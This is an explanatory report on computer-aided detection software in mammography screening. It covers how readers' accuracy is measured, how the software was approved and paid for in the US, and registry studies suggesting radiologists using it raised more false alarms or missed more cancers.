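# When AI assistance made expert readers less accurate in medical screening

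## Screening, its measures and the software that marks images

Medical screening examines people who have no symptoms, in the hope of finding disease early enough for treatment to work better. In breast screening, a woman has a mammogram, which is an X-ray of the breasts, and a trained specialist, usually a radiologist, decides whether to clear her or call her back for further tests (a recall). Other kinds of screening rely on people who examine slides of cells or steer a camera through the bowel. In this report, a reader is anyone who interprets a screening image, a slide or a live video.

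Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks places on an image that may show disease and leaves the decision to the reader. American breast clinics could buy it from 1998. Readers overlook things and a computer does not get tired, so checking the computer's marks was expected to help readers miss less. Several large studies then found that readers with the software raised more false alarms, or missed more disease, than readers without it. Newer AI systems have done better in some trials, which also needs explaining.

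### Why screening is hard, and how to score it

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that readers in American practice without CAD find about 4 to 5 cancers in every 1,000 screening mammograms. Someone who reads 50 mammograms at a sitting will therefore find one cancer every four or five sittings, on average. The percentage of correct answers is useless as a score, because a reader who cleared every woman without looking would be right more than 99 percent of the time.

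Researchers count how many women with and without cancer a reader recalls and clears. Suppose 10,000 women come for screening and 50 of them have breast cancer. The reader recalls 1,000 women, 40 of whom turn out to have cancer, and clears the other 9,000, 10 of whom also have it.

The reader recalls 1,000 of the 10,000 women, a recall rate of 10 percent. Sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom the reader flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the reader clears, is 8,990 out of 9,950, or about 90 percent. Positive predictive value, the share of recalled women who have cancer, is only 40 out of 1,000, or 4 percent. It is this low even for a decent reader, mostly because the disease is rare.

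The 10 cancers among the cleared women are harder to count because nobody knows about them on the day of screening. Some will cause symptoms and be diagnosed before the next screening. These are called interval cancers, and researchers have to link screening records to a cancer registry to find them. Lehman and colleagues followed each woman for 12 months or until her next screening mammogram, whichever came first, and counted any cancer diagnosed in that time after a clear result as a miss. A cancer that the reader overlooked but that caused no symptoms before the next screening is not counted as a miss, so measured sensitivity is somewhat too high.

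Now suppose the reader changes. Two quite different things can happen, and much of the argument about CAD turns on telling them apart. One is a move of the threshold, meaning how suspicious an image must look before the reader recalls the woman. The other is a loss of discrimination, meaning how well the reader separates diseased from healthy cases in the first place. In the same invented programme the possibilities might look like this:

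| Reader | Women recalled | Cancers found | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 40 of 50 | 80% | 90.4% | 4.0% |
| Lower threshold | 1,500 | 44 of 50 | 88% | 85.4% | 2.9% |
| Higher threshold | 500 | 34 of 50 | 68% | 95.3% | 6.8% |
| Poorer discrimination | 1,000 | 35 of 50 | 70% | 90.3% | 3.5% |

With the lower threshold, the reader finds four more cancers but raises 496 more false alarms. People can reasonably disagree about whether the extra cancers found justify the extra false alarms. Nobody would choose the last row, where the reader recalls as many women as before but finds five fewer cancers.

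Researchers measure discrimination separately from the threshold by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold and taking the area under the resulting curve, the AUC. The AUC is the chance that a reader will find the image of a randomly chosen woman with cancer more suspicious than that of a randomly chosen woman without it. A perfect reader scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. Changing the threshold moves a reader along the same curve and leaves the AUC unchanged, but losing discrimination lowers the curve and reduces the AUC.

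If readers in a study catch a few more cancers with an aid but also raise many more false alarms, that does not yet show the aid is worth paying for. The clinic might have gotten the same result without it by telling its readers to recall more women.

### How the older software worked

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved CAD for mammography on 26 June 1998. The product was the ImageChecker M1000, made by the Californian company R2 Technology. The trade report *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (Diagnostic Imaging, 1998) gives a list price of $179,500.

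Mammograms were still on film at the time. A laser digitiser turned each film into a digital image, and the software searched it using neural networks for two kinds of abnormality, microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium) and masses (lumps of denser tissue). According to Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System*, the radiologist reviewed the films in the conventional way, then looked at the marks on a video display, and then rechecked the marked places on the films for anything missed.

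The order of those steps was part of the approval. According to FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record for the device, the reader is to view the marks after finishing the initial reading. If readers look as carefully as before and never withdraw a suspicion because the software did not mark it, the marks can only add recalls, so sensitivity can rise or stay level but cannot fall. If sensitivity does fall on comparable cases, a reader has departed from the routine by taking a quicker first look, consulting the marks early, or dropping a suspicion that the software did not mark.

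The software could also fail in two ways on an image that contained a cancer. It might place no marks, leaving an unmarked cancer, or place marks only elsewhere on the image, leaving a wrongly marked cancer. (British studies call the marks prompts.) The difference matters because an image with no marks and one with misleading marks may influence a reader in different directions.

The evidence behind the approval came from test sets, which are collections of mammograms that researchers selected in advance. For one such study, *Potential Contribution of Computer-Aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography*, Warren Burhenne and colleagues (2000) gathered 1,083 cancers that screening had detected at 13 facilities. For 427 of them, they found the woman's previous mammogram, which a radiologist had cleared. With hindsight, the cancer was visible on 286 of those earlier films. Panels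 of radiologists who did not know the outcome judged that 115 had warranted recall. The software correctly marked the cancer on 89 of the 115, or 77 percent, and the researchers concluded that CAD could potentially have cut the readers' misses by that proportion.

The word "potentially" matters because the 77 percent describes where the software put its marks. Fewer cancers would be missed only if readers picked out the right marks and acted on them. To check for one side effect in ordinary practice, the researchers compared the recall rates of 14 radiologists before and after the system arrived and found no significant increase (8.3 percent before, 7.6 percent after). They did not make the same comparison for the number of cancers those radiologists found.

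Reports at the time of approval described a smaller gain. Oncology NEWS International reported that the system raised the number of cancers radiologists detected from roughly 80 in every 100 to almost 88. Edward Sickles, then head of breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, told Diagnostic Imaging that the system was "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist". He was comparing it with double reading, in which two readers judge each case and a third person or a panel usually settles disagreements. Later trials compared CAD with double reading directly.

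### The arithmetic of false marks

Cancers are much rarer in daily screening than in a test set full of them, so a larger share of the software's marks are false. Lehman and colleagues illustrated this with the most optimistic estimate they knew of, that CAD improves sensitivity by 20 percent. Detection would then rise from 4–5 cancers per 1,000 women to 5–6, or one more per 1,000. Among those 1,000 women, the software would also place 2,000 to 4,000 marks on tissue that is not cancer, an average of two to four per woman. The reader would have to dismiss essentially all of these false marks while acting on the one that identifies the additional cancer.

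In the invented programme of 10,000 women, a 20 percent gain means finding 8 of the 10 cancers that the reader missed. That would raise sensitivity to 96 percent, so the assumption is generous. The software would also make 20,000 to 40,000 false marks.

A reader who correctly dismisses 99 percent of the software's false marks can still end up with noticeably lower specificity. Wrongly acting on the other 1 percent means acting on 20 to 40 false marks per 1,000 women. If each of those marks is on a different woman whom the reader would otherwise have cleared, the recall rate rises from 10 percent to between 12 and 14 percent. The real increase would be smaller, because some of the marks will be on women the reader would have recalled anyway.

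Readers may also dismiss a correct mark. After dismissing thousands of marks, they have good reason to expect the next one to be false, and the mark on a cancer they missed looks like the others.

### How American clinics came to use it anyway

Few clinics bought CAD at first. Its use spread after Congress arranged extra payment for it. The Benefits Improvement and Protection Act of 2000 required Medicare, the federal insurance programme that covers older Americans, to pay $15 on top of the ordinary fee when a clinic converted a screening film to digital form and had a computer analyse it. The extra payment began in April 2001, under instructions in *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001) from HCFA, the agency that then ran Medicare. CAD got its own add-on billing code, at a higher rate, in 2002, and AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD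 reimbursement* (2003) reported a further rise to $19.13, effective March 2003.

Joshua Fenton, a physician at the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues later traced the effect in the records of Medicare enrollees aged 68 to 89. They found that CAD use rose from 4.8 percent of screening mammograms in 2001 to 26.9 percent in 2003, according to Health Imaging's *AIM*. Fenton's group pointed to lobbying by manufacturers, who saw Medicare coverage as critical to early sales, and to members of Congress who did not want to seem to deny women an advance in breast screening. Congress had also closed its technology assessment office in 1995, so it had no independent body to ask about the medical evidence.

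The use of computer-aided detection (CAD) continued to grow. Rao, Levin and colleagues (2010), in *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?*, counted 2.26 million Medicare screening mammograms with CAD in 2004 and 4.31 million in 2008, while the total number of screening mammograms barely changed. By 2008, 74 percent of screening mammograms used CAD, and the share was higher in private offices (81 percent) than in hospitals (70 percent).

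By 2015 Medicare's payment had dropped to about $7 per examination, but many private insurers paid more than $20, and Lehman and colleagues estimated the national cost at over $400 million a year. That estimate is rough but plausible. They cite 38.8 million mammograms a year in the United States, about 80 percent of them for screening, and CAD use in 83 percent of screening examinations. That makes some 26 million examinations with CAD, which would cost about $180 million at $7 each and about $515 million at $20 each.

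Lehman and colleagues found no gain in accuracy to offset the cost of CAD, and they questioned whether anyone should keep paying for it separately. In a commentary on their study, Fenton called on Congress to rescind Medicare coverage of CAD. The Hospitalist's *Computer-aided detection fails to improve mammographic accuracy* includes an adapted version of the commentary.

The separate payment for CAD did end, because the software had become routine. The stated rationale did not include the doubts about its accuracy. According to CPT Assistant's *CPT 2017 Radiology Code Changes* (2017), the American Medical Association, which maintains the country's list of medical billing codes, was merging pairs of services that doctors performed together at least 75 percent of the time, including mammography and CAD. In a notice to clinics, the insurer EmblemHealth (2016) said that the two CAD codes would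 disappear on 1 January 2017 and that the new mammography codes would include CAD. In a later Medicare billing notice, HHS, the federal health department, describes the screening code as including CAD "when performed", so the same code covers an examination with or without the software.

Clinics kept using CAD despite those doubts. John Keen, a radiologist in Chicago, and colleagues surveyed facilities with digital mammography and found that 91.4 percent used CAD in 2008, 90.2 percent in 2011 and 92.3 percent in 2016. According to Radiology Business, Keen's group suspected that radiologists valued CAD for spotting microcalcifications, and that many either did not know of the unfavourable registry studies or did not accept them. There is some reason to value CAD for this. Microcalcifications are often the visible sign of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond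 the milk ducts, and in some registry data, readers found more of it with CAD. Doctors disagree about how much finding it helps patients, since some of these growths would never become dangerous.

### How newer systems present their output

FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) distinguishes software that marks spots on an image from two other kinds that advise readers. Some programs estimate how likely disease is, for instance with a score for a lesion or a whole examination. Others do triage, reordering the reader's worklist so that the most suspicious cases come first. FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer-Assisted Detection and Diagnosis Software* has since put software that both detects and diagnoses in a separate class.

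These forms give the reader different information. An old-style mark points to a place without indicating how worried the reader should be. A score does indicate this, and if it is on the screen from the start, it influences the reading before the reader has formed a view. Triage can also influence the reading, because the reader knows that the software ranked a case at the top of the list as more suspicious than the others.

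The 2020 order also relaxed the rule on when readers see the marks. Its definition of CAD covers software that directs attention to parts of an image "during interpretation", whereas the 1998 approval had readers finish a first reading before seeing the marks. The order also moved CAD to a lighter approval route. Makers must still show in testing that the device improves readers' performance, but FDA turned down a commenter's request to require data from clinical use and periodic retraining of readers. It argued that nearly 20 years of regulation had produced no warning signals, and that it had received no reports of problems with these devices in the past ten years. The lack of reports is weak reassurance, because such reports are suited to devices that break down or hurt someone. If readers' sensitivity dropped slightly across hundreds of thousands of examinations, no single clinic would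 have anything to report.

Colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera, departs furthest from the original routine. The software analyses live video and draws a box around a suspected growth while the doctor is still moving the camera, so the doctor cannot complete an unaided look first. No one knows afterwards how many growths the doctor missed, so studies commonly measure performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth.

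### Three ways an aid could make a reader worse

Researchers mostly use three ideas to explain the disappointing results. One is automation bias, which covers the errors people make when they follow an aid that is wrong, or fail to act because it gave no alert. For example, a reader may recall a healthy woman because of a false mark, or pass over a cancer because the software did not mark it.

Anchoring is the tendency for a judgement to shift towards an answer seen beforehand. A reader who sees a low risk score before opening the image may need stronger evidence to call it suspicious than they would without the score.

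Deskilling is a lasting loss of the ability to do the task without the aid. It is easy to confuse with relying on the aid while it is available, since both can make a reader miss the same cancer. To tell them apart, researchers have to test how well the reader does without the software.

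## American registries: mammography before and after computer-aided detection

The fullest evidence on how CAD performed in ordinary American clinics comes from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a federally funded network that records how radiologists interpreted screening mammograms and links those records to cancer registries. Three large studies used the network's data. Joshua Fenton led the first two, published in 2007 and 2011, and Lehman and colleagues published the third in 2015.

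The clinics in these studies decided whether to buy CAD, which makes the results harder to interpret. A clinic that has just missed several cancers might buy the software and also urge its radiologists to recall more women. Recalls would then rise even if the software's marks had no effect. This is an example of confounding, in which some other difference between the readings with and without CAD creates an apparent effect of the software or hides a real one. Researchers can adjust statistically only for differences they have measured, such as the women's ages.

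### Seven clinics that adopted CAD

For the 2007 study, Fenton's group surveyed mammography facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado, and 43 replied. Those facilities had performed 429,345 screening mammograms on 222,135 women between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities began using CAD during that time, all with the ImageChecker system. Six then used it for every screening mammogram, and the seventh used it for about 80 percent.

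| | 36 clinics that never used CAD | 7 clinics before CAD | The same 7 clinics with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening mammograms | 313,259 | 84,900 | 31,186 |
| Cancers diagnosed within a year | 1,757 | 438 | 156 |
| Recall rate | 11.2% | 10.1% | 13.2% |
| Specificity | 89.2% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Sensitivity | 83.7% | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.3 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
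| Cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.20 |

At the seven clinics, specificity fell by 3 percentage points, which means about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer. The clinics read some 31,000 mammograms of such women with CAD, too many for chance to explain a difference of that size. Biopsies, in which a doctor removes tissue for testing, rose by about 20 percent.

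There is much less evidence on missed cancers. Sensitivity rose from 80.4 to 84.0 percent, but the CAD period included only 156 cancers. Radiologists caught 131, compared with about 125 at their old rate, so the apparent gain was roughly six cancers. The 95 percent confidence interval for sensitivity with CAD, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 77.3 to 89.4 percent. Fenton's group calculated that a proper test of the effect on sensitivity would need about 750,000 mammograms, half read with CAD. They estimated that, if the gain was real, clinics recalled about 157 more women and biopsied 15 more for each additional cancer found.

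### Objections to the 2007 study

Many radiologists disliked the result. Ridley (2007), in *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism*, collected the first reactions, including complaints that the two groups of clinics were too different to compare. Stamatia Destounis, a radiologist in Rochester, New York, pointed out that the clinics without CAD had older patients with denser breasts and longer gaps between mammograms, all of which affect how easily a radiologist finds cancer. The radiologists using CAD were also less experienced.

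These differences matter less when the seven clinics are compared before and after CAD, because their patients and radiologists changed little. Fenton's group also adjusted for the differences in an analysis of all 43 clinics and reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means that the odds were the same with and without CAD. For a woman without cancer, the adjusted odds ratio for a correct all-clear was 0.68 (confidence interval 0.64 to 0.72), so CAD was still associated with more false alarms after adjustment.

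Robert Nishikawa, a CAD researcher at the University of Chicago, also criticized Fenton's study for pooling clinics that adopted CAD with clinics that did not. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiologists pan study critical of computer-aided detection* (2007), he argued that the CAD group had more experienced radiologists and more double reading. Fenton's survey data suggest the opposite on both points. Radiologists with under ten years' experience read 27 percent of the mammograms in the CAD period, compared with 17 percent at clinics that never used CAD. Among clinics that answered the question about double reading, two of the six that adopted CAD sometimes had a second radiologist read the images, as did 20 of the 36 that did not adopt it.

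Regression to the mean may also explain part of the increase, but probably not all of it. Before they bought CAD, the seven clinics had a recall rate of 10.1 percent, compared with 11.2 percent at the other 36. If their rate was low partly by luck, it would have risen towards the average anyway, but that rise should have stopped somewhere near 11.2 percent, and the rate reached 13.2 percent.

Critics also suspected that the radiologists had not yet learned to use the software. Ferris Hall of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, who wrote the journal's accompanying editorial, called the failure to assess this a possible flaw, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Why NEJM study CAD wrong*. Fenton's group had tested for it. When they excluded the first three months of CAD use at each clinic, the odds ratio for specificity moved further from 1, to 0.62. They also found no change in the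 effect over time. The clinics had used CAD for 18 months on average, and Fenton told Ridley that a learning curve that long would be "important in its own right". None had used it for much more than two years, however, so the data cannot show what happens after five years.

The complaint about outdated software was harder to answer in 2007, because the manufacturer had updated ImageChecker since 2002 and fewer false marks would presumably mean fewer needless recalls. Fenton's group replied in the paper that they knew of no community-practice study showing that newer versions found more cancers. Their later study and Lehman's covered more recent years.

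Another weakness, which got less attention, was that the main models did not adjust for calendar year. If American radiologists in general were recalling more women between 1998 and 2002, that trend would have contributed to the difference between the earlier readings without CAD and the later ones with it.

The American College of Radiology (2007) correctly noted that the study could not show how many cancers radiologists would have missed without the software. No one had recorded what each radiologist thought before seeing the software's marks. The college also pointed out that the reported loss of accuracy came from false alarms, not from finding fewer cancers, so it is unclear whether the radiologists had become any less able to recognise cancer.

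### A lower threshold or poorer discrimination?

A statistic called d′ (pronounced "d-prime") gives a rough measure of discrimination from sensitivity and specificity alone:

d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 97.7 percent about 2. In this model, every mammogram arouses some degree of suspicion in the radiologist. The degrees of suspicion form one bell curve for women without cancer and another, higher up the scale, for women with cancer. The distance between the centres of the two curves is d′, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. If a radiologist lowers the threshold, z(sensitivity) rises and z(specificity) falls by the same amount, so their sum, d′, stays the same. This holds exactly only if the two curves are equally wide, which is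 called the equal-variance assumption.

For the seven clinics in the 2007 study, the calculation is:

- before CAD: z(0.804) + z(0.902) = 0.86 + 1.29 = 2.15
- with CAD: z(0.840) + z(0.872) = 0.99 + 1.14 = 2.13

The radiologists' d′ was almost the same before and after computer-aided detection (CAD). With a d′ of 2.15, they could have raised their sensitivity to about 84.4 percent without any software by lowering their threshold until specificity fell to 87.2 percent. The clinics reached 84.0 percent with CAD. On these figures, CAD had roughly the same effect as telling radiologists to recall more women, but it cost more.

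The equal-variance assumption is unlikely to be exactly right. Cancers range from obvious to barely visible, so suspicion may well vary more among women with cancer. If the curve for women with cancer were about 13 percent wider than the curve for women without it, the results before and after CAD would reflect the same discrimination. The small number of cancers is a larger problem. Across the confidence interval for sensitivity, d′ with CAD ranges from 1.88 to 2.38, so discrimination could have fallen or risen.

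Fenton's group reached a different conclusion by fitting a statistical model to the readings from all the clinics. The model gave an AUC of 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without, a statistically significant loss of discrimination. Under the equal-variance assumption, those areas correspond to a d′ of about 1.60 and 1.98. The seven clinics' own figures would give nearly equal AUCs of about 0.934 with CAD and 0.936 before it.

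The two methods use different comparisons. The model used the radiologists' graded assessments, which range from negative to highly suggestive of cancer. It compared readings made with CAD to all those made without it, which came mostly from the 36 other clinics, so its result depends on how well the adjustments accounted for differences between clinics. Nishikawa told Diagnostic Imaging that the curve looked incorrect to him and contradicted all the other clinical data.

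The paper's adjusted odds ratios also fit poorly with a large loss of discrimination. The ratio was 0.68 for clearing women without cancer and 1.46 for recalling women with cancer. If radiologists changed only their threshold for recall, the two ratios should multiply to about 1 (under an assumption much like the one behind d′), and their product is 0.99. The ratio for women with cancer is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.81 to 2.63. Still, the 2007 data are strong evidence that false alarms increased but weak evidence that radiologists became worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

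Fenton suspected an effect other than a shifted threshold. He suggested to Diagnostic Imaging that CAD might lead radiologists to find some cancers while missing others that the software did not mark. These gains and losses could cancel out in the totals. Carl D'Orsi of Emory University, a co-author, told Ridley that the main lesson was to use CAD as designed, with radiologists making their own evaluation first. D'Orsi had also worked on the Warren Burhenne test-set study and held shares in the manufacturer.

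### Twenty-five clinics and a smaller effect

Fenton's group repeated the study with more clinics and later data. Fenton told Yee (2011), in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, that the earlier work had covered few facilities in the first years of adoption and had not looked at the size or stage of the cancers. The new study covered more than 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women, taken at 90 facilities in seven states between 1998 and 2006. Twenty-five of the facilities adopted CAD and used it for an average of 27.5 months.

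False alarms rose again, but by a sixth as much as in the 2007 study. At the clinics that adopted CAD, specificity fell from 91.9 to 91.4 percent and the recall rate rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent, according to NEJM Clinician. The drop in specificity amounts to about 5 extra false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. The CAD group also included many more cancers than in the 2007 study, 1,013 compared with 156.

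The adjusted results appear in the abstract that forms the body of cancer.fr's *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*:

| Measure | Odds ratio with CAD | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.87 | 0.85 to 0.89 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.89 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Sensitivity, all breast cancer | 1.06 | 0.84 to 1.33 |
| Sensitivity, invasive cancer | 0.96 | 0.75 to 1.24 |
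| Sensitivity, ductal carcinoma in situ | 1.55 | 0.83 to 2.91 |

Multiplying the ratios for specificity and overall sensitivity gives 0.92. This is consistent with a slight loss of discrimination, but the interval for sensitivity is wide enough that there may have been no loss. The results rule out a large improvement in the share of cancers caught, at least as the study measured it.

This study was not wholly independent of the one from 2007. It included the same three states and years, so the two probably share many records. That makes the drop in the size of the effect more striking. Newer software, more practised radiologists, or something unusual about the first seven clinics might explain it. The role of software versions is hard to assess because the study did not report whether all 25 clinics used the same product, as Levman (2013) noted in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided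 Detection of Breast Cancer*. Whatever the explanation, a 3-point fall in specificity is a poor guide to what CAD did in the average American clinic.

Yee reported that after the clinics adopted CAD, the number of cancers their radiologists detected fell from 3.6 to 3.2 per 1,000 mammograms, and the number of invasive cancers fell from 2.8 to 2.3. Sensitivity did not change, so the radiologists detected fewer cancers because fewer of the women screened had cancer. The apparent decline disappeared when the group adjusted for age, hormone therapy and other factors, and the adjusted odds ratio for detecting cancer was 1.01, according to MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy* (2011). Anyone comparing only the unadjusted detection rates would have wrongly attributed the decline to the software.

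The critics repeated some of their earlier objections. In *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*, Michael Linver, a radiologist in New Mexico, told Yee that data from 1998 to 2006 were too old to reflect current software. The researchers also acknowledged that digitising the films might add noise. They had also assumed that clinics with CAD used it for every mammogram. If some mammograms in the CAD group were read without it, the study would understate any effect of CAD, good or bad.

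Other specialists took the results as a criticism of how radiologists used the software. Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh suggested to Yee that radiologists might be growing complacent about subtle masses, despite knowing that CAD was worse at marking these than calcifications. Bonnie Rush, who ran a breast imaging consultancy in San Diego, suspected that some radiologists looked at the marks before the images. The registry data cannot confirm either idea because they record only the final assessment.

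### Cancers that nobody counts as missed

Jacob Levman, a biomedical engineer at the University of Oxford, raised a more technical objection. One-year follow-up leaves out cancers that a radiologist overlooks and that cause no symptoms before the next screening. Levman argued that CAD could help find exactly these cancers, so leaving them out makes the software look less useful than it is.

Levman gives the hypothetical example of a screening centre that detects 800 cancers in a year, while another 200 women are diagnosed after a clear mammogram. Measured sensitivity is 800 out of 1,000, or 80 percent. If the centre then adds CAD and finds 100 more cancers that would otherwise have waited for a later screening, measured sensitivity becomes 900 out of 1,100, or 81.8 percent. But those 100 cancers were also present and missed without CAD. Counting them would lower the original sensitivity to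 800 out of 1,100, or 72.7 percent, and the gain from CAD would be 9.1 points instead of 1.8.

The arithmetic is right, and it weakens any claim that Fenton's studies prove CAD finds no additional cancers. But it does not explain a drop in sensitivity, because each additional quiet cancer adds one to both the cancers found and the total, which can only raise the percentage. Differences between the clinics are a likelier reason that those with CAD had lower sensitivity than those without it in the 2011 study. Levman suggested that the problem might help explain this gap, but it cannot do so on its own. The problem also has no bearing on the false alarms.

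Nishikawa made a related argument about detection rates, which AuntMinnie's *CARS flawed methodology invalidates many breast CAD studies* (2011) reported from a conference in Berlin. Suppose that 100 new cancers develop every year, and that radiologists miss 20 of them but always find those a year later. Each screening then includes 100 new cancers and 20 missed the year before, and radiologists detect 100 of the 120. If CAD halves the number of misses, they detect 110 in its first year and miss 10. The following year there are only 110 cancers to find, and radiologists again miss 10, so they detect 100. The detection rate has returned to its original level, although women now get their diagnoses earlier.

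Nishikawa concluded that before-and-after studies should look for smaller, earlier-stage cancers rather than a higher number of cancers. The 2011 study did so and found no benefit. The mean size of invasive tumours was 18.6 millimetres before CAD and 19.4 millimetres with it, a difference chance could explain, and the share that had not spread to the lymph nodes hardly changed. After adjustment, invasive cancers were no more likely to be stage I, the earliest stage, with CAD. An average of 27.5 months is a short time for such a benefit to show, but by Nishikawa's reasoning it should have begun to appear once radiologists were catching cancers one screening round earlier.

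The same dispute affected attempts to combine studies. In 2008 Taylor and Potts pooled ten studies of CAD in screening mammography and found a significant rise in recalls but no significant improvement in cancer detection. Nishikawa objected that they had mixed before-and-after studies with studies in which each radiologist records an opinion on a mammogram, looks at the CAD marks and then records a second opinion. When he combined seven large studies of the second kind alone, he found that the marks raised sensitivity by 9.3 percent and recalls by 12.4 percent. Positive predictive value barely changed, from 5.0 to 4.9 percent.

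That is a respectable result, and the design has a great advantage because the same radiologist reads the same images with and without the marks, so differences between clinics drop out. But a radiologist who knows the marks are coming may take a quicker first look, as Nishikawa acknowledged, so the opinion recorded before the marks is not equivalent to a reading without CAD. If the radiologist then overlooks a cancer and the software fails to mark it, it would count as missed both times, and the study would not attribute the miss to CAD. The design is therefore good at showing how many cancers the marks help radiologists find, but it shows almost nothing about the cancers they miss because they are relying on the marks.

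CAD's defenders also pointed to a review of 231,221 mammograms by Matthew Gromet, head of breast imaging at a practice in Charlotte, North Carolina. According to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, Gromet found that CAD gave a single reader higher sensitivity with only a small rise in recalls. Levman puts the gain at 9 percent, but lists the review among the studies that did not match readings of the same images, so it is open to confounding, like Fenton's work. The review also came from one practice, whose radiologists may have used the software more carefully than most.

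### More ductal carcinoma in situ

Across the registry studies, radiologists using CAD found relatively more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts, but no more invasive cancer. At the seven clinics in the 2007 study, detection of DCIS rose by 34 percent, from 1.17 to 1.57 per 1,000 mammograms, while detection of invasive cancer fell by 12 percent, from 2.98 to 2.63. DCIS rose from 28.1 to 37.4 percent of detected cancers.

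The change was less certain than the percentages suggest. In the CAD period the clinics found 49 cases of DCIS and 82 invasive cancers, compared with about 36 and 93 expected at the old rates. Neither difference was statistically significant on its own, and the change in DCIS's share of all cancers only just was. That share rose partly because radiologists found fewer invasive cancers. ACR referred to a significant increase in the detection of DCIS, but this was true only of the share.

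Later data make the shift more credible. In Lehman's study, radiologists detected 1.2 cases of DCIS per 1,000 digital mammograms with CAD and 0.9 without (adjusted odds ratio 1.39, 1.03 to 1.87). For invasive cancer, the rates were 2.9 with CAD and 3.0 without. DCIS detection probably rose because the software is better at marking microcalcifications, a common sign of DCIS, than masses. A radiologist who acts on more marks will therefore find more DCIS in particular. If radiologists had simply lowered their threshold for every kind of abnormality, they should have found more invasive cancers as well.

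Whether women benefit depends on what the additional DCIS would have done if no one had found it. Stephen Feig, a radiologist at the University of California, Irvine, told Ridley that most DCIS found on mammograms is real cancer that would become invasive. Fenton replied that many of these growths may grow too slowly to come to light in a woman's lifetime, or that mammograms without CAD would catch them early enough. If Feig is right about most of the additional cases, clinics should eventually see fewer or smaller invasive cancers. The 2011 study found no sign of smaller ones, but a couple of years of CAD use is too short a time to tell.

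DCIS also complicates the measurement of sensitivity. It seldom causes symptoms, so when a radiologist overlooks it, the miss is seldom counted within a year. In Lehman's study, measured sensitivity for DCIS was over 93 percent with and without CAD, compared with 82 to 85 percent for invasive cancer. Finding more DCIS therefore raises overall sensitivity, even if the DCIS would never have harmed the women. Levman argues that one-year sensitivity hides some of CAD's benefit, but some of the sensitivity CAD appears to add may benefit no one.

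### Digital mammograms and 107 radiologists

Lehman and colleagues addressed several of the earlier criticisms. They used only digital mammograms, 625,625 of them, taken between 2003 and 2009. The 271 radiologists worked at 66 facilities and used CAD for 495,818 of the readings. The study included 3,159 cancers, 639 of them among the readings without CAD.

Overall, CAD made little difference. Sensitivity was 85.3 percent with it and 87.3 percent without, and specificity was 91.6 and 91.4 percent. Radiologists detected 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results, so inexperience with the software does not explain the lack of benefit. False alarms did not rise with CAD, although they had in the 2007 study.

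The researchers also fitted curves of sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for the 135 radiologists who had read at least one mammogram of a woman with cancer. They measured the area under each curve over the range of false-alarm rates seen among these radiologists, scaled so that a perfect reader would score 1. The area was 0.84 with CAD and 0.88 without, a significant difference. As in 2007, the comparison was partly between different groups of radiologists.

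The most interesting result concerns the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, because comparing radiologists with themselves removes lasting differences in skill, which the comparison between clinics could not do. Their sensitivity was 83.3 percent with CAD and 89.6 percent without. After adjustment, the odds that they would recall a woman with cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Specificity was 90.7 percent with CAD and 89.6 percent without, with no clear difference after adjustment (odds ratio 1.02).

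| Readings | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton 2007, seven clinics before CAD | 80.4% | 90.2% | 2.15 |
| Fenton 2007, the same clinics with CAD | 84.0% | 87.2% | 2.13 |
| Lehman 2015, 107 radiologists without CAD | 89.6% | 89.6% | 2.52 |
| Lehman 2015, the same radiologists with CAD | 83.3% | 90.7% | 2.29 |

This time the calculation points to a loss of discrimination. If the 107 radiologists had only become stricter, enough to raise specificity from 89.6 to 90.7 percent, their sensitivity would have fallen by about one point, to 88.4 percent, but it fell by more than six. The calculation assumes that suspicion varies equally among healthy women and women with cancer, but this assumption doesn't explain the difference. For both results to lie on one ROC curve, suspicion would have to vary more than four times as widely among healthy women as among women with cancer,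 which is hardly believable.

If the figures are taken at face value, these radiologists missed about 17 in 100 cancers with CAD and about 10 in 100 without it. The result calls for caution, as Lehman's group said, because it came from a subgroup, and researchers who examine many subgroups will find some striking differences by chance. The top of the confidence interval, 0.97, is also only just below 1.

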